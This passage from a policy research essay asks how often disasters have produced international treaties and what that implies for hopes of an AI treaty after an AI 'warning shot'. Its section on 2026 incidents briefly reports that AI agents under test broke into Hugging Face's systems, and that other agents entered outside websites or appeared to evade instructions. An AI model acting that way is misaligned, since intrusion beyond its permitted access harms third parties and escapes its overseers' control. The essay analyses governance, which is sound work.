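No earlier published count seems to start from catastrophes in several fields and record which of them led to treaties. The closest equivalent is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, which compared 85 countries over eight years to see whether those with more frequent or more severe natural hazards improved their national policies for reducing disaster risk. After controlling for income, hazard type and the quality of each country's initial policies, it found that they generally did not. This result fits the low share found here, though a government can change its own policy without persuading any other state.

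Treaty databases list agreements rather than catastrophes, so they don't measure the share of catastrophes that led to binding law. *What We Know (and Could Know) About International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020) describes how the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB) has grown since 2002 to cover more than 3,000 agreements. The IEA Database Project, which runs it, has also coded the clauses and institutional features of 152 original agreements and 20 protocols and amendments. Because this coding covers only what the agreements contain, someone would have to trace each agreement through its negotiating record to find out how many followed a disaster.

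Such a count would probably show that most environmental agreements did not arise from a disaster. According to *Resilience to exogenous shocks in environmental management regimes in the Arctic* (2019), states have signed close to 400 multilateral environmental agreements since 2000. Known examples that followed a disaster, such as the *Erika* compensation protocol and the South-East Asian haze agreement, are a tiny part of that total.

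The studies of river treaties come closer to measuring this share, but they don't show how often sudden disasters led to treaties, and their finding on rain looks unreliable. Candau and Gbandi's *Nature's Law and Water Treaties* reports that more rain encourages such treaties, whereas their 2023 study linked the treaties to less rain.

### What the successes had in common

To avoid cherry-picking failures, the table below compares the eight successes with the worst event in each field that did not lead to worldwide binding law. Depending on the field, "worst" is measured by accident rating, oil spilled, deaths, fragments produced or financial loss.

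The six features are:

- **Default rules:** a standing organisation could bind states on the subject unless they objected.
- **Earlier text:** a worldwide draft or voluntary text with similar duties existed before the event.
- **Powerful victim:** the event seriously harmed a permanent member of the Security Council, Germany or Japan.
- **Clear source:** within a year, nobody seriously disputed where the harm came from.
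- **Culprit could block:** the state blamed could stop a binding text in the main forum.
- **Narrow industry:** most of the cost of a rule would fall on one industry.

| Event | Default rules | Earlier text | Powerful victim | Clear source | Culprit could block | Narrow industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon* | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Amoco Cadiz* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
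| KAL 007 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bhopal | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chernobyl | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Koko and *Khian Sea* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total for the eight successes | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Minamata | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Atlantic Empress* | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
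| Fengyun-1C | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global financial crisis | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H1N1 influenza | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fukushima | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MH17 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| NotPetya | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Total for the eight failures | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Five of the features were about as common among the catastrophes that led to binding law as among those that didn't. An earlier text was equally common in both groups, which counts against the idea that disasters produce law when a draft is ready. Having a text may still help, but governments can leave it voluntary, as they did with the norms on cyberattacks that existed before NotPetya.

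The largest difference between successes and failures is that the culprit could block a rule in four of the failures and none of the successes. If those four cases were distributed at random among the sixteen events, all four would be failures about once in 26 tries. That is suggestive, but comparing six features makes it more likely that at least one would show such a pattern by chance.

The pattern also depends on debatable answers for KAL 007 and Chernobyl. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution on KAL 007 before other states took the matter to ICAO, and it could have broken the consensus among the experts who drafted the Chernobyl conventions. Changing both answers to "yes" would leave two successes and four failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anyone answering these questions today also knows how each case ended, and may be inclined to decide that a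 government that accepted a rule could not have blocked it.

With eight events in each group, a feature would have to appear in at least five more events in one group than in the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Studying combinations of features is even less practical, because six yes-or-no features have 64 possible combinations and there are only sixteen events.

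The *Torrey Canyon* spill and Fukushima match on all six features in the table, yet the spill led to new treaties and Fukushima led only to soft law at the global level. One difference missing from the table is industry interests. Tanker owners favoured a common rule, while reactor owners faced expensive refits.

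## Whether the hope for a disaster-driven AI treaty rests on selected cases

People who expect an AI disaster to bring international rules usually argue from a handful of past disasters, most often Chernobyl. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a conversation with the head of an AI company. The executive expected governments to step in only after "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and he regarded that as the best case. In the worse case, governments would stay out until a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. NDTV reported that Russell had made a similar comparison at a summit in India earlier in 2026. That November, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming (Kennedy 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

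A few people hope for such an event. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

Russell's executive was talking about governments stepping in, which could mean national law alone. National law is much easier to get than a treaty, which needs the consent of governments that the disaster may not have affected. The United States, for example, required double hulls on tankers two years before the IMO did.

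### The cases that AI writers use

Two texts make the argument in detail. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), studies the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, chosen because they differed in global impact and in the responses they met. The Option Space covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, chosen because they are well documented, are often cited by AI writers and led to varying amounts of cooperation.

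| Case study | Text | Authors' verdict on the international result | Worldwide outcome class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The Option Space | No agreement | Soft law only |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | The Option Space | Success | New treaty in force |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Option Space | Success | New treaty in force |
| Financial crisis, 2007–09 | Wilkinson and colleagues | Success | Soft law only |
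| WannaCry, 2017 | Wilkinson and colleagues | Minimal, despite reforms in Britain | No specific result so far |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Both | Failure in the Chatham House paper, mixed in the other | Binding amendment |

Three of these six events led to worldwide binding law, compared with eight of the 53 on the severity lists. Six events picked at random from those lists would include three or more such events less than 4% of the time, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

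Most of the skew in the cases comes from a sensible choice to study both successes and failures. Explaining why only some disasters lead to agreements requires examples of each, but looking for both pushes the share of successes towards half. Neither the Chatham House paper nor The Option Space presents its cases as a measure of how often disasters lead to treaties, and The Option Space calls its findings a "rough map", not a predictive model. To their credit, both include failures. The Chatham House paper adds climate change as a crisis that has not produced adequate commitments.

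The events that the two texts mention only in passing were selected less carefully. They include SARS, the West African Ebola epidemic, Fukushima, the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After those attacks, the IMO amended its safety convention to require security plans for ships and ports. Adding these five events brings the total to six of eleven, or 55%, close to the 59% for famous cases in general.

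Some broader claims in the Chatham House paper also go further than the record supports. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind". That is fair if national reforms count, but 30 of the 53 events on the severity lists led to no specific worldwide text, even a voluntary one. They also write that international regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone. The Option Space points out that states wrote the Antarctic and outer space treaties before any major disaster, though it predicts that competition and domestic politics will make such early agreement harder for AI.

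The six case studies omit tanker spills, which are the clearest examples of a government forcing an expensive rule on others. The United States and the European Union did this by threatening to close their ports.

### Where the two texts disagree

| Subject | Wilkinson and colleagues | The Option Space |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Capable bodies already exist | Capable bodies already exist |
| Cause | Experts and governments understand what happened | Evidence clearly shows who or what was responsible |
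| Harm | All major powers suffer alike | Damage crosses borders |
| Politics | A few authorities can act quickly, without the usual vetoes | Governments' interests point the same way |
| Solutions | Draft treaties are recommended, but are not one of the four conditions | A workable response is ready |

Whether the 2008 financial crisis counts as a success depends on whether non-binding agreements count. Wilkinson and colleagues say the crisis met all four of their conditions, and they list the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III banking rules as its results. The Option Space does not study the crisis, but it examines whether events led to international agreements, and it contrasts Chernobyl with Fukushima because Fukushima produced only a non-binding plan. Basel III is also non-binding, so the 2008 crisis counts as a failure by that standard.

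Either standard can be reasonable, depending on what AI rules would have to do. If testing AI models before release protects a country even when others do not test theirs, as bank capital rules do, voluntary standards like Basel III could achieve a lot. But a government that slows its AI companies while a rival does not may think it has made itself less safe. It would want assurance that the rival was slowing down too, and the response to the 2008 financial crisis offers no model for that.

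Assessments of COVID-19 differ for a similar reason. Wilkinson and colleagues stress the lack of coordination during the pandemic and the weak commitments afterwards. The Option Space gives more weight to the texts that states adopted, including a Pandemic Agreement, which it describes as legally binding but which still has not taken effect.

The severity lists give little support to the condition about equal harm. Of the eight events that led to worldwide binding law, only COVID-19 seriously harmed all the major powers, and Wilkinson and colleagues count it as a failure. The *Torrey Canyon*'s oil reached two countries. The paper also draws a different lesson from WannaCry, suggesting that responses to narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate than responses to broad disruption. Its evidence for this is mostly British. It credits the attack with helping to clarify what states may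 not do in cyberspace, but the UN's norms on the subject date from 2015, two years before the attack.

The Option Space's conditions also have problems. The condition that governments' interests be aligned is nearly circular, because it is hard to judge whether they were aligned without looking at whether the governments agreed. The condition that a solution be ready relies heavily on the ozone case, where The Option Space repeats the common but only partly correct belief that substitutes for CFCs were already available.

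The response to one accident may prepare an industry to respond to the next. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. When Chernobyl happened, the industry already had a working system to copy, and the institute became the model for a worldwide association of reactor operators, though neither arrangement was treaty law.

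### Whether AI belongs with past disasters

In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (August 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger rejects the usual comparisons. He argues that politicians could risk waiting for a disaster in other fields because their own lives were not clearly at risk. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and nothing guarantees that a smaller one would come first. Krueger thinks leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. He prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. He notes that after the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union at least professed to want complete disarmament.

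Krueger is right that few events on the severity lists threatened the people who negotiate treaties. COVID-19 was a partial exception, since it put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, yet the resulting treaty is unfinished. The danger to any one leader was small compared with the danger Krueger has in mind, so the unfinished treaty is weak evidence against him.

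Nuclear weapons are a stronger test, and they mostly count against his optimism. Leaders who fear a rival's weapon often respond by arming, and governments that saw what an atomic bomb could do tried to build one before their enemies did. The Baruch Plan for international control failed in 1946, and even a partial ban on tests took another seventeen years.

They might behave differently if they feared the technology more than the rival. The disagreement is therefore about what would persuade them. Krueger thinks growing public concern, job losses and incidents less harmful than a disaster could be enough. If so, an AI treaty might come without a disaster, as the Antarctic Treaty did, and how often disasters lead to treaties would matter much less.

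The objection shows that the 15% figure is not a forecast for AI, but not whether it is too high or too low. The personal danger to leaders could make an agreement more likely, while AI's military and economic value could make one less likely, as such value has for nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

### Whether a warning would come and be heeded

Some writers doubt that a useful warning will come. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, was written to accompany a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to stop it. It adds that a disaster people survived would probably come from a much weaker system, and that the survivors could easily draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might blame misuse and ask for freedom to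 build better defences.

*Preparing for a warning shot* replies that early writing on AI safety assumed a rapid change from apparent safety to catastrophe. That assumption looks weaker now, partly because AI systems have proved very good at some tasks and poor at others. The events of 2026 support this reply, since AI systems misbehaved in public before anything irreversible happened.

Governments may not act on such a warning, since near misses have a poor record of prompting agreements. Three Mile Island led only to voluntary guidelines and the false missile alarm of 1983 led to nothing, though the Cuban missile crisis did produce the US-Soviet hotline.

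*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a successful warning. The event must be likely, early enough to matter, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, turn against further AI development, and have a suitable policy ready. The essay leaves out the last condition when it grades possible disasters, because having a policy ready depends on preparation and not on the event.

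An engineered pandemic would be vivid and sudden, but it might be impossible to show that AI had helped to cause it. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 and where the 1918 influenza began. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer to hide them. Doctors would also be using AI to fight the disease, which would weaken any hostility towards AI.

Military uses have the opposite problem, because a striking success on the battlefield would make governments want more AI. After an attack on power or water supplies, companies could offer AI as the best defence. People might also get used to such attacks if they worsened gradually. The essay concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning will bring an adequate response.

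However, the essay supports an immediate halt to making general AI more capable, which sets a very high bar for an adequate response. Most laws that followed disasters made a dangerous activity safer but let it continue. Tankers still carry oil, and some governments backed the Chernobyl conventions to save nuclear power. The phase-out of CFCs came closest to a ban, and it depended on replacing them with other chemicals. A halt may require a public backlash, but states have written more modest treaties without one.

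*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people recognise an event as a warning only if they already understand the danger it points to. The ozone hole fits this well, because scientists had already warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. By contrast, nobody needed a theory to understand the shooting down of an airliner. AI incidents seem closer to the ozone hole, since their importance depends on what people expect later systems to do.

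### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world (Muncaster 2026, *OpenAI*). Other companies also disclosed that AI agents had got into outside websites or appeared to evade instructions. Critics blamed many of these events on the companies' poor security (Ortutay 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

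The security specialist Cris Thomas, one of the critics Muncaster quotes, said that humans had designed the experiment and decided it was safe to continue. The prediction that people would explain a warning away has therefore partly come true. But human error does not rule out new law. The *Torrey Canyon*'s captain and Chernobyl's operators made serious mistakes, and treaties followed both disasters. Blaming human error is more likely to affect what kind of rule governments consider. If poor security was to blame, they may settle for stricter security standards at AI companies.

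The break-in did far less known damage than a cyberattack such as NotPetya, and it would not appear on a list of disasters chosen by severity. It counts as a catastrophe only because it exposed a danger. Its source was unusually easy to identify for a cyber incident, because OpenAI admitted responsibility within weeks.

The main diplomatic response has been talks between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington, which ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

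Each government instead issued its own statement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American statement used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one used "AI". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. By contrast, a signed memorandum established the 1963 hotline.

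Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Eight days later neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

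Both steps had precedents before the incidents. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended emergency back-channels in March 2026, four months before the break-in. The incidents may have made the channel more urgent, but the November statement has no obvious connection to them.

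The outcome so far is best classed as only bilateral soft law. Even this is generous, because the published passages about the channel refer to incidents in general and do not name Hugging Face or OpenAI. Under a strict reading of the naming condition, it would be classed as "no specific result so far". The Council of Europe's AI convention cannot count because states adopted it in 2024.

By early December there was no sign that the dialogue had held the session planned for November. It is too early to call the response a failure, because only about five months have passed since July. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, and all the other successes on the severity lists took longer.

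The quickest binding result would be a signed agreement between the United States and China on the incident channel, like the one Washington and Moscow signed for the hotline. A worldwide treaty would be much harder. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its confidential models. Either country could keep its own companies outside a treaty.

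The ten-year window for the July break-in ends in July 2036. Ten years may be too long for AI, because a treaty adopted in 2035 would have to govern systems nine years newer than the ones that prompted it.
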